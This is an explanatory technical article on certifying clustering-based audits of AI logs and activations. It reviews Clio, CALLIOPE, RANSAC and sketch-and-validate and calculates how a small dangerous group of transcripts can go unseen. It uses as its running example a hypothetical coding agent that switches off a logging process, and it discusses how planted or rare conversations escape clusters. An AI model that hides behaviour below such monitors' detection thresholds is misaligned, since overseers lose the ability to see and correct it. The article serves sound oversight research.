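# Auditing large clusterings of AI activations and logs by random subsampling and consensus

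## What is clustered in AI monitoring, and what would certify the result?

Clustering sorts a large collection of items into sets of similar ones, without labelling any item beforehand. Companies that run AI models, and the outside evaluators who test those models, use it to survey what the models do. People send AI assistants millions of messages a day, far more than any team could read. A classifier can search the records for a kind of misbehaviour that somebody has already described, while clustering is used to look for kinds that nobody has. Software groups similar records, and a language model writes a title for each group. A reviewer then reads a few thousand titles instead of a million records, looking for any that describe behaviour the models should not show.

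If the reviewer finds nothing alarming, the records may be clean, or the clustering may have grouped a small dangerous set with a large harmless one. One check that takes little compute is to cluster many small random samples of the data and trust whatever the samples agree on. How much the auditor can rely on that agreement depends on what data was clustered and what they want to conclude.

### Transcripts, embeddings and activations

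A transcript is the full record of one conversation or one agent run. In an agent run, a model works through a task by itself with tools such as a web browser or a command line. A log is a collection of transcripts.

Clustering algorithms work on vectors (lists of numbers), so a separate, usually small, language model first converts each text into a vector called an embedding. This model is trained so that texts with similar meanings get embeddings that lie close together.

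As the model under study reads or writes, each of its layers computes a vector, called an activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Activations are clustered because they may carry information that never reaches the text. A conversation of 1,000 tokens needs only one embedding but yields 1,000 activations at every layer.

### Two ways to cluster

The workhorse is k-means. The analyst picks a number k, and the algorithm looks for k points, the centres, such that every item lies close to one of them. If $x_i$ is the vector of item i, and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the centre of the cluster that holds it, the cost to minimise is

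$$J=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i-\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2$$

or, in words, the squared distance from each item to its own centre, added up over all n items. The usual procedure, which Stuart Lloyd published in 1982, starts from k guessed centres and alternates two steps. It assigns each item to the nearest centre, and then it moves each centre to the average of the items assigned to it. Neither step can raise J, and the procedure stops when no item changes cluster.

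Suppose four items lie on a line at 1, 2, 9 and 10, with k = 2 and starting centres at 1 and 2. The first assignment gives {1} and {2, 9, 10}, so the centres move to 1 and 7. The item at 2 is now nearer to the centre at 1, so it switches groups. The centres move to 1.5 and 9.5, and nothing changes after that. The sum of squared distances from the items to their centres is then 1. A bad start can leave the procedure in a worse arrangement that neither reassigning items nor moving centres improves, so practitioners run it from several starts and keep the result with the smallest sum.

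If we add a fifth item at 30 and keep k at 2, the clustering with the smallest sum of squared distances to the cluster means puts 30 by itself and groups 1, 2, 9 and 10 together, for a sum of 65. Keeping {1, 2} separate and grouping 30 with {9, 10} would give about 281.

Density-based clustering instead groups items that lie in crowded regions. In its best-known version, DBSCAN, the analyst sets a radius and a minimum count. An item is dense if at least that many items, itself included, lie within the radius. Dense items within the radius of each other join the same cluster, and a non-dense item within the radius of a dense one joins its cluster. The remaining items are left unclustered as noise. With a radius of 1.5 and a minimum of 2, the five items give {1, 2}, {9, 10} and one noise item at 30. The analyst doesn't have to choose the number of clusters. A later variant, HDBSCAN, drops the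 single radius and looks for clusters that persist across a range of radii.

A group is a set of similar items that exists in the data whether or not an algorithm finds it, while a cluster is a set that an algorithm puts together. With the item at 30 included, the five items contain two tight groups, but k-means puts both in one cluster. K-means can also produce clusters where no groups exist, since it divides even an evenly spread set of items into k clusters.

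### How Clio works

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) is an unusually full public account of a clustering pipeline in use. Anthropic built the Clio system to survey users' conversations with its Claude models, and Claude models also do most of the reading in the pipeline.

A run starts with a random sample of conversations. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, summarizes the user's overall request in each conversation in at most two sentences, leaving out names and other private details. An embedding model turns each summary into a vector of 768 numbers, and k-means clusters the vectors. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then names each cluster after reading 50 random summaries from inside it and 50 of the nearest summaries from outside it. To build a hierarchy, Claude proposes broader headings for groups of about 40 nearby clusters, removes duplicates, files each cluster under the best-fitting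 heading, and repeats the process until the top level is short enough to browse. An analyst can start from a few dozen broad headings and work down to thousands of narrow ones.

The embedding covers only the short answer, not the conversation, so which conversations count as similar depends on the question. The same conversations will group differently if the question is about the user's prompting style rather than the topic. If the answers omit a behaviour, no clustering algorithm can recover it.

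The choice of k matters nearly as much. Tamkin and colleagues disclose that k grows with the size of the dataset and can reach many thousands, but they withhold the values because a reader could use them to work out how much coordinated abuse could occur without forming its own cluster. This is a sensible precaution, but by taking it they also concede that some amount of coordinated abuse would not form its own cluster.

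Clio uses k-means, chosen after trying other clustering methods, to mark out neighbourhoods in what its paper calls "a continuous manifold of conversation types". By that description, most Clio clusters are useful for navigating the data but don't correspond to distinct groups, and their borders could have been drawn elsewhere.

The naming step can hide things too. The prompt asks for a name that reflects most of the summaries, not just one or two. If a cluster of 100 conversations holds 10 dangerous ones, the 50 summaries in the prompt will include about five of them, and a model that follows the instruction will name the cluster after the other 45. (The same prompt also asks for specific language about harmful topics, which pulls the other way. How the two instructions balance out in a mixed cluster is an empirical question.)

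Other teams have made similar choices about scale. *Urania* (2025), a study of privacy methods that includes a simplified Clio, sets k so that clusters average about 150 conversations. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) applies k-means to 202,590 conversations donated by ChatGPT users in four countries, with k = 500 for each country, which gives about 100 conversations per cluster. It then merges the clusters into 36 to 53 topics per country, or roughly 1,000 conversations per topic. The topic analysis leaves out 5 to 9% of conversations, typically very short, off-topic, multilingual or code-heavy ones. That is reasonable for a study of health advice, but an auditor looking for odd behaviour would want to start with the omitted conversations. *Hodoscope* (2026) applies the summarise-and-embed method to the individual actions of AI agents.

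Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) avoid embeddings in *CALLIOPE* because they consider them convoluted and lossy. They object that a language model extracts rich text, an embedding discards much of its detail, and another model then tries to reconstruct what the cluster was about. Instead, a language model writes a summary and a few keywords for each conversation, a program counts the keywords, and a language model proposes topics from the most frequent ones and sorts the conversations into them. This removes the need for k-means but seems unlikely to help much with rare behaviour, because a keyword that occurs in 50 conversations out of a million is unlikely to make the list. The system repeats the procedure inside each topic, where fewer keywords are more frequent than the rare one, so a small group might surface at a lower level if all its conversations land in the same branch.

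### What a run costs, then and now

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run over 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, assuming 1,000 tokens per conversation and 100 conversations per cluster. The last column below gives the cost of the same token counts at October 2026 list prices, with Claude Haiku 5.5 for the summaries and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for everything else.

| Step | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost in 2024 | Same tokens, October 2026 |
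|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise every conversation | 130 million | 10 million | $45.00 | $18.00 |
| Name 1,000 clusters | 1 million | 50,000 | $3.75 | $2.50 |
| Build the hierarchy | 18,000 | 600 | $0.06 | $0.04 |
| Total | | | $48.81 | $20.54 |

Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists prices of $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists $2 and $10 for Sonnet 5.5, and a 50% discount for work that can wait. The discount would bring the total to about $10, but two things raise the cost. The newer models split the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than Haiku 4.5 did, and Haiku 5.5's reasoning can't be turned off (Willison 2026, *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*), so each two-sentence summary also requires some billable thinking. At 200 tokens of thinking per conversation, that adds $10 before any discount. A guess of $15 to $40 for 100,000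 short chats seems about right.

Short chats are a shrinking share of what has to be monitored, though. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) describes sessions that increasingly consist of long agent runs, which chat transcripts no longer fully capture. (It also describes a switch from seven-day snapshots to a continuous daily sample.) Reading 100,000 agent transcripts of 90,000 tokens each with Haiku 5.5 would cost $900 for the input alone. At 110,000 tokens each, it would cost $5,500, because the price per token rises fivefold once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens.

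Nearly all the cost in the table comes from having a model read the transcripts. The table omits the k-means step, which adds very little. Comparing a million 768-number vectors with 10,000 centres takes about 8 trillion multiplications per pass, which a modern graphics processor completes in seconds. Taking a small random sample therefore saves substantial money only if it happens before the model reads the transcripts, which leaves most of the log unread. Once the embeddings exist, clustering all million of them is affordable. The economic case for small samples is stronger for long agent transcripts and activations than for the short chats on which Clio was developed.

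By August 2026, Clio had been renamed Anthropic Insights and had users outside the company. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford and Oxford, and the evaluation organisation METR, each asked their own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations. Claude answers a fixed set of questions about each conversation, and software clusters the open-ended answers. Anthropic warns that results depend on how researchers word their questions and that mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) adds that if a question asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will supply one every time, however trivial. An auditor who asks what the model did wrong, without allowing the answer "nothing", will therefore get a log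 full of small faults that make the serious ones harder to find.

### What Clio's validation measured

The main test used 19,476 synthetic conversations. Tamkin and colleagues wrote 20 broad categories by hand, such as "financial planning and investment", and had Claude generate narrower subcategories and then conversations in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without being given the categories. The researchers then fixed the upper level of the hierarchy to the 20 true categories and had Claude assign each cluster to one of them. 94% of conversations ended up in the category they came from, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 conversations covering 18 concerning topics, such as drug manufacturing, the figure was 84%. The researchers attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness, which they think also lowered the quality of the synthetic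 conversations, and partly to overlap between categories.

This is decent evidence that Clio describes the bulk of a dataset correctly, but very little evidence about how it handles small groups, mainly because each of the 20 categories in the test held about 970 conversations, or 5% of the data. A group of 50 in a million has a share of 0.005%, which is a thousand times smaller. In a test set of 19,476, that share is about one conversation, so the test could not include such a group. Even if the same test had used a million conversations, losing all 50 would have changed the score by only 0.005 percentage points.

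The scoring also doesn't penalize Clio for merging two quite different subcategories into one cluster, as long as both belong to the same broad category. Such mergers can hide small groups, for example by putting questions about poisons in a cluster about household chemistry. When Clio had to choose its own top-level headings, it misfiled a significant fraction of the geopolitics conversations under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", even though geopolitics had hundreds of members.

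In manual checks, reviewers judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. The main failure was in long conversations on several topics, where the summary sometimes omitted some of the requests. Reviewers also checked 5,904 cluster assignments in 183 clusters and found that, on average, 3% of a cluster's conversations did not clearly belong there. That error rate is low by most standards, but in a log of a million conversations it would still leave about 30,000 that did not clearly belong in their clusters, 600 times the size of a group of 50. A larger problem is that checking the members of existing clusters cannot reveal a group that never got its own cluster.

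### Stated limits, and the privacy thresholds

Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio cannot conclusively prove that a behaviour is absent, since flaws in the pipeline or deliberate evasion could let harmful behaviour go undetected. They expect the embedding model and k-means to do worse on rare, outlying topics, and they call the system "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns", such as a single case of extreme misuse. Clio did catch real abuse, including a network of spam accounts, but those accounts produced a large cluster.

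In research runs, Clio's privacy rules remove small groups by dropping every cluster that falls below a minimum number of conversations or separate accounts. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a summary for general readers, explains that a topic with very few users might expose individuals. Anthropic now plans to raise these minimums substantially in future studies.

According to Tamkin and colleagues (December 2024), when Anthropic's staff run safety searches for abuse, they switch off the minimum cluster sizes and the automatic check that deletes clusters containing private information, and a small number of authorised people can trace results back to accounts. The 2026 appendix concerns research runs, and its privacy analysis expressly excludes internal use. So if a safety run misses a group of 50, the group was lost in the sampling, the summaries, the k-means step or the naming, rather than removed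 by a privacy filter.

In the 2026 appendix, Anthropic considers an outsider who plants conversations to influence the clusters. It judges the attack impractical, partly because the planted conversations would have to survive random sampling from a very large volume of traffic and then cluster together tightly. These two requirements help protect privacy, but they also make it harder for an auditor to find a small dangerous group of conversations that arises on its own, because that group has to meet them too.

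### What it would mean to certify a clustering

Certifying a clustering for an audit means stating, with a given confidence, that the procedure has found every group above a given size and distinctness in a given body of data. A group counts as found only if it reached a human reviewer in a form the reviewer could recognise, so a correct cluster with a misleading title does not count. The claim has no definite meaning unless it specifies the confidence level, the minimum size, the minimum distinctness and the body of data.

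The smallest group size is the easiest to state. The claim that there is no dangerous group can be tested only if it sets a minimum size, such as 50 transcripts, because otherwise a single transcript could always refute it.

Distinctness is harder. One workable measure is the distance between the group's average vector and that of its nearest large neighbour, divided by the typical spread of items around those averages. But any such measure depends on how the items are represented. Fifty runs in which an agent sabotages unrelated tasks might sit close together if the summaries were written to answer "did the agent act against instructions?", but be scattered across the whole log if the question was "what task did the user set?". Cohen and colleagues similarly note that the standard quality scores for clusterings assume that closeness in the embedding matches what the analyst cares about.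 A certificate therefore has to state the question and the embedding as well as the distance.

A confidence level of 95% means that if a log contained a group of the stated kind and auditors repeated the audit many times with fresh random samples, they would find the group in at least 95% of the repeats. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the log is clean, because that chance also depends on how likely dangerous groups were before the audit.

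The last item is the population, meaning the data the claim covers. Clio's published results cover users on the Free and Pro plans but not business customers, and the main sample of a million conversations spans about a week in October 2024. One of Clio's two sampling methods picks individual model outputs at random, which makes long conversations more likely to be included than short ones. Such details can matter more than the quality of the clustering. If a log is a random 1% of all traffic, a group of 50 transcripts in the traffic contributes half a transcript to the log on average, so even a perfect clustering of the log would usually not reveal the group.

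By this standard, Clio's 94% score certifies nothing about small groups, and the Clio paper doesn't claim otherwise. The score comes from a synthetic population and is reported without a minimum group size or a measure of how distinct the groups are.

### The running example

As a running example, suppose a log holds 1,000,000 transcripts, and 50 of them form a dangerous group, such as runs in which a coding agent switches off a logging process before finishing its task. An auditor works with random subsamples of 10,000 transcripts, each 1% of the log, and wants to certify at 95% confidence that the log contains no group of 50 or more transcripts as distinct as this one. Assume first the easiest case, in which the embeddings place the 50 close together and far from everything else.

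At 100 transcripts per cluster, a clustering of the full log has 10,000 clusters, and the dangerous group would fill half of an average cluster. A subsample clustered at the same rate has 100 clusters. It would contain about 1,000 transcripts on a topic that makes up 10% of the log, which is roughly the share Clio found for web and mobile app development, but an average of only 0.5 transcripts from the dangerous group. Sketch and validate clusters one small draw and tests the result on another, so it has to rely on draws with about this few dangerous transcripts.

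## How does random sampling with consensus work?

Sketch and validate is based on RANSAC (random sample consensus), a method that computer vision researchers use to fit simple shapes to unreliable data. Both methods build many models, each from a small random sample, test each one on other data, and keep the one with the best result. They differ in how much data the test uses and in what happens to the items that don't fit, and both differences affect an auditor looking for 50 transcripts in a million.

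### RANSAC

Fischler and Bolles introduced the method in *Random Sample Consensus* (1981) for data in which a significant share of the measurements are grossly wrong. They mainly used it to work out where a camera stood from a photograph of landmarks with known positions. Software that looks for landmarks in an image sometimes picks the wrong object, and the resulting error can be as large as the width of the image.

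Least squares, the usual way to fit a line, works poorly with such errors. It minimizes the sum of squared vertical distances from the line to all the points, so one distant point can outweigh many near ones. For example, if six points lie on the line y = x, from (0, 0) to (5, 5), and a faulty seventh is at (6, −8), least squares gives y = 2.5 − 0.5x, which slopes down even though the first six points slope up.

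RANSAC goes about it differently:

1. Draw the fewest points that fix the model. For a line, that is two.
2. Compute the line through them.
3. Count how many of all the points lie within a chosen tolerance of the line.
4. Repeat many times, and keep the line with the highest count.

The seven points form 21 pairs, and the tolerance is 0.5. Fifteen pairs consist of two good points, and each of those gives the line y = x with a count of six. The other six pairs include the faulty point, and their lines pass within the tolerance of only the two points that define them, for a count of two. A single draw picks a good pair 71% of the time, and three draws all fail to pick one about 2% of the time.

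RANSAC resists errors for two reasons. First, each point adds either one or zero to the count, however far it lies from the line. Moving the faulty point from (6, −8) to (6, −8000) would make the least squares line far steeper, but RANSAC would still return y = x with the same six points. Second, each draw is small, which makes it more likely to contain no faulty points. If 30% of the points are faulty, a draw of two avoids them all 49% of the time, but a draw of ten does so less than 3% of the time.

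Matas (2020) lists RANSAC beside Peter Rousseeuw's least median of squares (1984), a statistical method with a similar aim. Least median of squares picks the line with the smallest median squared distance to the points, so the worse-fitting half can lie anywhere.

These methods are designed to ignore the minority. If the point at (6, −8) were a correct record of something rare, RANSAC would still return the same line. If four more points formed a real line, RANSAC would still choose y = x, which has six points, no matter how often the loop ran. The count cannot distinguish errors from a small real pattern, because both consist of points that disagree with the winning line. This suited Fischler and Bolles's problem of locating a camera, since a camera is in only one place and every measurement that contradicts its true position is wrong. An auditor, however, needs to find a dangerous group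 that is part of the minority.

RANSAC produces a list of the points outside the tolerance, which an auditor could read first. K-means assigns every item to a cluster, so it produces no such list.

Later versions can find several structures. Fisher (2002), in *The RANSAC (Random Sample Consensus) Algorithm*, describes the simplest one: when enough points agree with a line, remove those points and run the procedure again on the rest. In the example above, the second round would find the line with four points. (J-linkage, which Toldo and Fusiello published in 2008, avoids the rounds by drawing many candidate lines and then grouping points that agree with the same candidates.)

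Working in rounds would suit an auditor better, but it requires deciding how many agreeing points are enough. Fisher notes that this number depends on how many structures the data hold and what share of the data belongs to the one being fitted, and the auditor knows neither. The number must also be higher than chance alone would produce. If 1,000 points are scattered evenly over a square with sides of 1, and the tolerance is 0.005 on either side of the line, a line straight across the square will have about ten points near it by chance, so a real line of eight points would not stand out.

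### Clustering one draw and testing it on another

Traganitis, Slavakis and Giannakis (2015), in *Sketch and Validate for Big Data Clustering*, adapted this loop to clustering. Their aim was speed: they wanted to cluster data sets too large for ordinary methods at nearly the same accuracy. They give five algorithms under the name SkeVa. The one closest to the audit of a log draws data points, and it works like this:

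1. Draw a small random set of items, the sketch, and sort it into K clusters with k-means.
2. Draw another small set from the remaining items, the validation draw, and put each of its items in the cluster with the nearest centre.
3. Recompute every centre as the average of all its members from both draws.
4. Reassign the sketch items to the nearest recomputed centre, and count how many stay in the same cluster.
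5. Repeat for a fixed number of draws, and keep the sketch with the highest count. Then assign every item in the full data to the nearest centre of that sketch.

Write S for the sketch, c(x) for the cluster that item x received in step 1, and c′(x) for the one it received in step 4. The validation set is

$$V=\{x\in S : c(x)=c'(x)\}$$

and the score is |V|, the number of items in it. The name is a little confusing, because the validation set contains items from the sketch and none from the validation draw.

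Suppose the sketch holds five items on a line, at 1, 2, 5, 9 and 10, and K is 2. K-means gives {1, 2, 5} and {9, 10}, with centres at 2.67 and 9.5. The validation draw holds two items at 0 and two at 7. The items at 0 join the left cluster and move its centre to 1.6, while the items at 7 join the right cluster and move its centre to 8.25. The sketch item at 5 is now 3.4 from the left centre and 3.25 from the right one, so it switches to the right cluster. The other four stay, so the score is 4 out of 5.

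Items in the validation draw can affect the score only by moving a centre. If the sketch is 1, 2, 9 and 10 and the validation draw is 1, 2, 9 and 30, the item at 30 joins the right cluster and moves its centre from 9.5 to 14.5. Every sketch item stays in its cluster, so the score is 4 out of 4, even though one validation item is 20 away from its nearest neighbour.

RANSAC counts agreement over the whole data set, whereas sketch and validate counts it over a small sketch after adding a small validation draw. Traganitis and colleagues name this as one of the two main differences between the methods. The other is that RANSAC fits models and their method clusters data. In the running example, with a sketch and a validation draw of 10,000 transcripts each, ten repetitions would cover about 18% of the log, but the final clusters would come only from the winning sketch, which is 1% of the log.

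The size of the sketch also removes much of RANSAC's protection against outliers, although the method still repeats and scores its samples as RANSAC does. A sketch needs several items from every cluster, so it can't be as small as two points. If 1% of the items are strays, a sketch of 100 items contains no strays 37% of the time, and a sketch of 10,000 practically always contains some. K-means then includes them in its averages, and Traganitis and colleagues point out that it is sensitive to outliers because it squares distances. *Large-scale Clustering using Random Sketching and Validation* (Traganitis, 2015), a master's thesis that collects and extends the work, leaves versions that can handle outliers to future research.

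The paper writes this algorithm with a kernel, a function that gives the similarity two items would have if they were mapped to another space, often one with many more dimensions. This lets k-means separate groups that no flat boundary could separate in the original space. If the kernel is the plain inner product, the algorithm is ordinary k-means.

### Drawing coordinates

Another algorithm, for data with a very large number of coordinates per item, takes a random sample of the coordinates and keeps all the items. It is the natural version for activations, whose vectors can have thousands of coordinates.

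The algorithm draws a few coordinates and runs k-means on every item, using only those. It then draws some further coordinates and computes each cluster's average on them, which extends the centres without another run of k-means. Finally, it assigns every item to the nearest extended centre, measuring distance on both sets of coordinates together. If $\check{x}_n$ is item n on the sketch coordinates and $\bar{x}_n$ is the same item on both sets, the validation set is

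$$V_D=\{x_n : c(\check{x}_n)=c(\bar{x}_n)\}$$

This set can contain any item in the data, whereas the version that draws items limits it to members of the sketch. Drawing coordinates removes no transcripts, so a group of 50 keeps all 50 members in every draw. However, the draw may miss the coordinates that set the group apart.

A sequential version saves time by adding the validation coordinates one at a time and recomputing the score after each. If the score is below the best score from any earlier sketch, the algorithm abandons the sketch and draws a new one. It can also stop adding coordinates once the score has settled. In the experiments of Traganitis and colleagues, a small number of added coordinates was enough to judge a sketch, so the algorithm never used most of them.

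### Two ways to score a draw

The simplest score is the count |V|. Traganitis and colleagues write that one can think of it as the empirical probability of correct clustering. That seems too generous, because the count measures whether a clustering holds up when a little more data is added, and a wrong clustering can hold up too. In the example with the item at 30, a clustering that put 9, 10 and 30 in one cluster got a perfect score.

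They also offer a score that rewards clusters for being far apart and compact. It uses Fisher's discriminant ratio, here F, which compares the distance between each pair of centres with the spread around them:

$$F=\sum_{j}\sum_{k\neq j}\frac{\lVert \mu_j-\mu_k\rVert^2}{\sigma_j^2+\sigma_k^2},\qquad f(V)=|V|\,e^{-1/F}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the centre of cluster j and $\sigma_j^2$ is its sample variance. If F is 0.5, the clusters overlap heavily and the multiplier reduces the count to 14% of its value. If F is 10, it reduces the count only to 90%. The multiplier never exceeds 1, so a cluster with almost zero variance can't push the score to infinity.

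This works for a handful of clusters, but the sum has K(K − 1) terms, which is 9,900 for the 100 clusters of a subsample in the running example. Even if the terms average only 1, the multiplier is 0.9999, and the score ranks draws almost exactly as the plain count does. The formula is also undefined for a cluster with one member, because the sample variance divides by the number of members minus one. An auditor would have to modify it for these clusters, which might hold a lone dangerous transcript.

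### Comparing densities instead of clusters

All the versions so far run k-means on every sketch. Two further algorithms, one for drawing items and one for drawing coordinates, postpone clustering until they have picked a winner. They judge a draw by its estimated density, a smooth curve or surface that is high where items are crowded. To get it from a draw of n items, the algorithm places a small bell-shaped bump on each item and averages the bumps:

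$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\kappa(x_i,x)$$

where $\kappa(x_i,x)$ is the height at x of the bump centred on item i. To compare two densities p and q, the algorithm uses the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence,

$$\Delta(p,q)=-\log\frac{\left(\int p(x)\,q(x)\,dx\right)^2}{\int p(x)^2dx\int q(x)^2dx}$$

which is zero when the densities are identical and grows as they overlap less.

Each draw has to pass two tests. First, its density must differ strongly from a single bump, because a draw with only one bump probably came from one cluster and represents the whole data poorly. Second, its density should barely change when the algorithm adds a validation draw. A new draw replaces the current winner only if it does better on both tests, so a draw that looks slightly more like a single bump than the current winner never reaches the second test, even if it would have done much better there. After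 the last draw, the algorithm runs k-means once, on the winning draw, and assigns everything else to the resulting clusters.

Traganitis and colleagues accept some loss of accuracy to save computation. The saving hardly matters to an auditor at the scale of the running example, since k-means on 10,000 embeddings takes little compute.

Anyone implementing these algorithms should follow the paper's text rather than its listings. In the version that draws items, the text chooses the trial with the highest count, but the listing has "argmin", which picks the lowest. A program that followed the listing would keep the least stable draw. This is almost certainly a misprint. Traganitis repeats the "argmin" in the thesis, but a closely related algorithm for networks in the same thesis has "argmax", as does the original paper's algorithm for drawing coordinates. The density version has a smaller mismatch.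 The text compares the density of the sketch before and after adding the validation draw, while the listing compares the combined density with that of the validation draw alone.

### What the tests measured

The original paper tested the algorithms on these data sets:

| Data | Items | Coordinates per item | Clusters | What the algorithm drew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1,000 | 2,000 to 500,000 | 5 | Coordinates |
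| Mass spectra of cancer patients and healthy people | 100 | 10,000 | 2 | Coordinates |
| Photographs of faces | 30 | 10,304 | 3 | Coordinates |
| Data from the 2010 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest | 10,000 | 2,990,384 | 2 | Coordinates |
| Synthetic | 100,000 | 5 | 5 | Items |
| Handwritten digits | 35,000 | 784 | 10 | Items |

Each run used 10 draws, or 20 for the KDD Cup data. Every run of k-means started from five different sets of centres and kept the best result, and the plotted figures are averages over 50 repetitions. Traganitis and colleagues report relative accuracy, which is the share of items in the correct cluster divided by the share that k-means achieves on the full data. A relative accuracy of 1 therefore means the method did as well as full k-means, which may still be poor on difficult data.

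When the method drew coordinates, its accuracy approached that of full k-means as the draws got larger, and it took much less time. The strongest alternative was random projection, which replaces the coordinates with a smaller number of random mixtures of them. Random projection was faster than the sequential version at 2,000 coordinates but slower at 500,000, where computing the mixtures became slow.

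The test with 100,000 items, split into five clusters of 20,000, most resembles a log. Sketches of 100 items, with validation draws of 100 more, came close to the accuracy of full k-means. That accuracy depends heavily on the equal cluster sizes, so it may not hold for a log of a million transcripts. A sketch of 100 contains about 20 items from each cluster, and the chance that it misses at least one cluster is about one in a billion. In the running example, a sketch of 10,000 contains an average of 0.5 transcripts from the dangerous group. The test also used the density version, so it is no evidence about the count of items that keep their cluster.

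The original paper tried that count on drawn items only once, on the handwritten digits. The sketches contained 2,000 to 7,000 of the 35,000 images (6% to 20%), and each digit makes up about a tenth of the images. The accuracy again approached that of clustering everything. The timings apply when the similarity of every pair of images is already in memory. For a million transcripts, a table of these similarities would have a trillion entries and take up about 8 terabytes at 8 bytes per entry, so an auditor would have to compute the similarities afresh for each draw.

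Traganitis also used the count to find communities in networks, such as circles of friends on Facebook. The largest network had 10,000 members and 13 communities, and 200 members belonged to no community. The algorithm approached the quality of slower methods as the sketches grew, but we can't tell from the accuracy figure what happened to communities with very few members. Traganitis also warns that a good draw becomes very unlikely when most pairs of members have no recorded similarity.

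### The assumptions behind the tests

The tests differ from a search for a rare group in several ways:

| | In the tests | In an audit of a log |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clusters | Known, and given to the algorithm | Unknown |
| Size of clusters | Equal in the synthetic tests, at 20% of the data each | From about 10% of the log down to 0.005% |
| Membership | Every synthetic item comes from one of the clusters | Many transcripts may lie between groups |
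| Shape | Synthetic clusters are bell-shaped clouds around random centres, sometimes well separated | Depends on the question and the embedding |
| Standard of comparison | K-means on the full data | Whether a dangerous group exists |
| Measure of success | Share of all items in the correct cluster | Whether a reviewer sees the group |

Knowing the number of clusters helps the method. In the synthetic tests, K is 5 because the data came from five clouds, so the draws can agree on a correct answer. When an analyst sets k at 100 for convenience, different draws may divide the same data differently, and a low count might reflect only those differences.

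The most serious problem is that accuracy is measured relative to full k-means, so a sketch that reproduces full k-means perfectly also reproduces its mistakes. If k-means on the whole log would merge the 50 dangerous transcripts with a harmless cluster, a relative accuracy of 1 would mean that the sketch had merged them too. If full k-means did isolate them, a sketch that missed the group would lose at most 50 correct assignments in a million, too few to be visible in any of the plots.

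None of this counts against the paper's own goal, which was to find a substitute for full k-means that needs less computation. The method achieves that for large clusters. The paper's evidence consists of numerical tests, and it leaves "rigorous performance analysis" of the framework to future research.

### The follow-up on subspaces

Traganitis, Slavakis and Giannakis (2015) supplied part of that analysis the same year. *Large-scale subspace clustering using sketching and validation* applies the density version to subspace clustering, where each cluster lies near its own line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface. For each sketch, they check that its density has more than one peak and compare that density with the density of a validation draw at least as large. They then run the computationally intensive subspace clustering once, on the sketch whose density was closest to that of its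 validation draw. As they note, the comparison does not address the clustering itself, only whether a sketch is informative.

The paper's main addition is a theorem that gives a minimum number of draws for reaching a chosen probability of at least one good draw. A draw is good if its estimated density lies within a chosen distance of the true one. The theorem assumes that the data come from a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds. Fewer draws cannot reach the chosen probability, but the proof doesn't show that the minimum is enough.

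Even a guarantee of a good draw would be of little use to an auditor, because a draw can count as good without containing a single member of a small group. The distance that defines "good" comes from the squared difference between the two densities, summed over the whole space. Leaving out a group that holds 0.005% of the data adds about four million times less to that sum than leaving out an equally compact group that holds 10%.

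The experiments are more demanding than those in the original paper because some of the clusters are unequal. The synthetic data had 6,400 items in five clusters, the largest with 2,400 items and the smallest with 400, or about 6%. With 100 draws to choose from, the method beat a rival that clusters a single random draw. The plotted accuracies for this test lie between 35% and 75%. The advantage over a single draw was smaller on a set of handwritten digits, which Traganitis and colleagues think may be because the clusters there were equal in size. That fits the idea that choosing among draws is most useful when a single draw can easily be unrepresentative. But a 6% share of the data is still 1,200 times the share held by the dangerous group in the running example.

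The largest test used a million poker hands, which the method sorted into the ten standard types, from a hand with nothing to a royal flush. Each hand was a list of five suits and five ranks. The method chose among 150 sketches of 500 to 800 hands each. It again beat the single draw, but the accuracy reported in the thesis was between 21% and 30%. Normalised mutual information, which runs from 0 for no relation between the clusters and the true types to 1 for a perfect match, stayed at or below 0.001. The thesis describes these levels as surprisingly low.

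They don't report how common each type of hand was. If the hands resembled a random deal, about half contained nothing, so putting all million in a single cluster would have scored about 50%. There would also have been about 240 hands with four of a kind, 14 straight flushes and one or two royal flushes, which would make this the only test with groups as rare as the one in the running example. The clusters had almost no relation to the true types, rare or common.

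The failure is weak evidence against the procedure, because hands of the same type are not groups of nearby points. Two royal flushes in different suits share no cards, while a hand with one pair can differ from a hand with nothing by one card. No method that relies on distance should be expected to find these types. But the test does illustrate a danger for an audit. The procedure compared 150 sketches and returned the one that best matched its validation draw, and nothing in that process revealed that the clusters were useless. The problem was detectable only because the correct hand types were already known.

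Two of the three authors later pursued the same goal with a different method, compressing the data with random projections (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2017, *Sketched Subspace Clustering*). They mention sketch and validate as one of several ways to handle data with many coordinates.

### From clustering to auditing

The tests in these papers use synthetic vectors, mass spectra, photographs, handwritten digits, contest data, poker hands and networks. None of them involves AI transcripts or activations, and none measures how often the method finds a rare group. The proposal to audit logs this way combines the loop of drawing and testing from computer vision, the scores from research on large-scale clustering, and the summaries and embeddings from systems such as Clio. An auditor can't take a miss rate from any of these sources and would have to calculate one for the combined method, starting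 with the chance that a random sample contains enough of the dangerous transcripts to form a cluster.

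## How many draws, and how large, before a small group appears?

RANSAC has a formula for the number of draws that is nearly right for fitting lines. Sketch and validate has its own version, but it sets such a low standard for a good draw that it gives no assurance about any particular group, so an auditor needs a different calculation.

### RANSAC's count

Let w be the share of points that lie on the line, m the number of points in a draw, and p the confidence the user wants. A draw contains only good points with probability of about $w^m$. R independent draws all fail to do so with probability $(1-w^m)^R$. Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for R gives

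$$R=\frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-w^m)}$$

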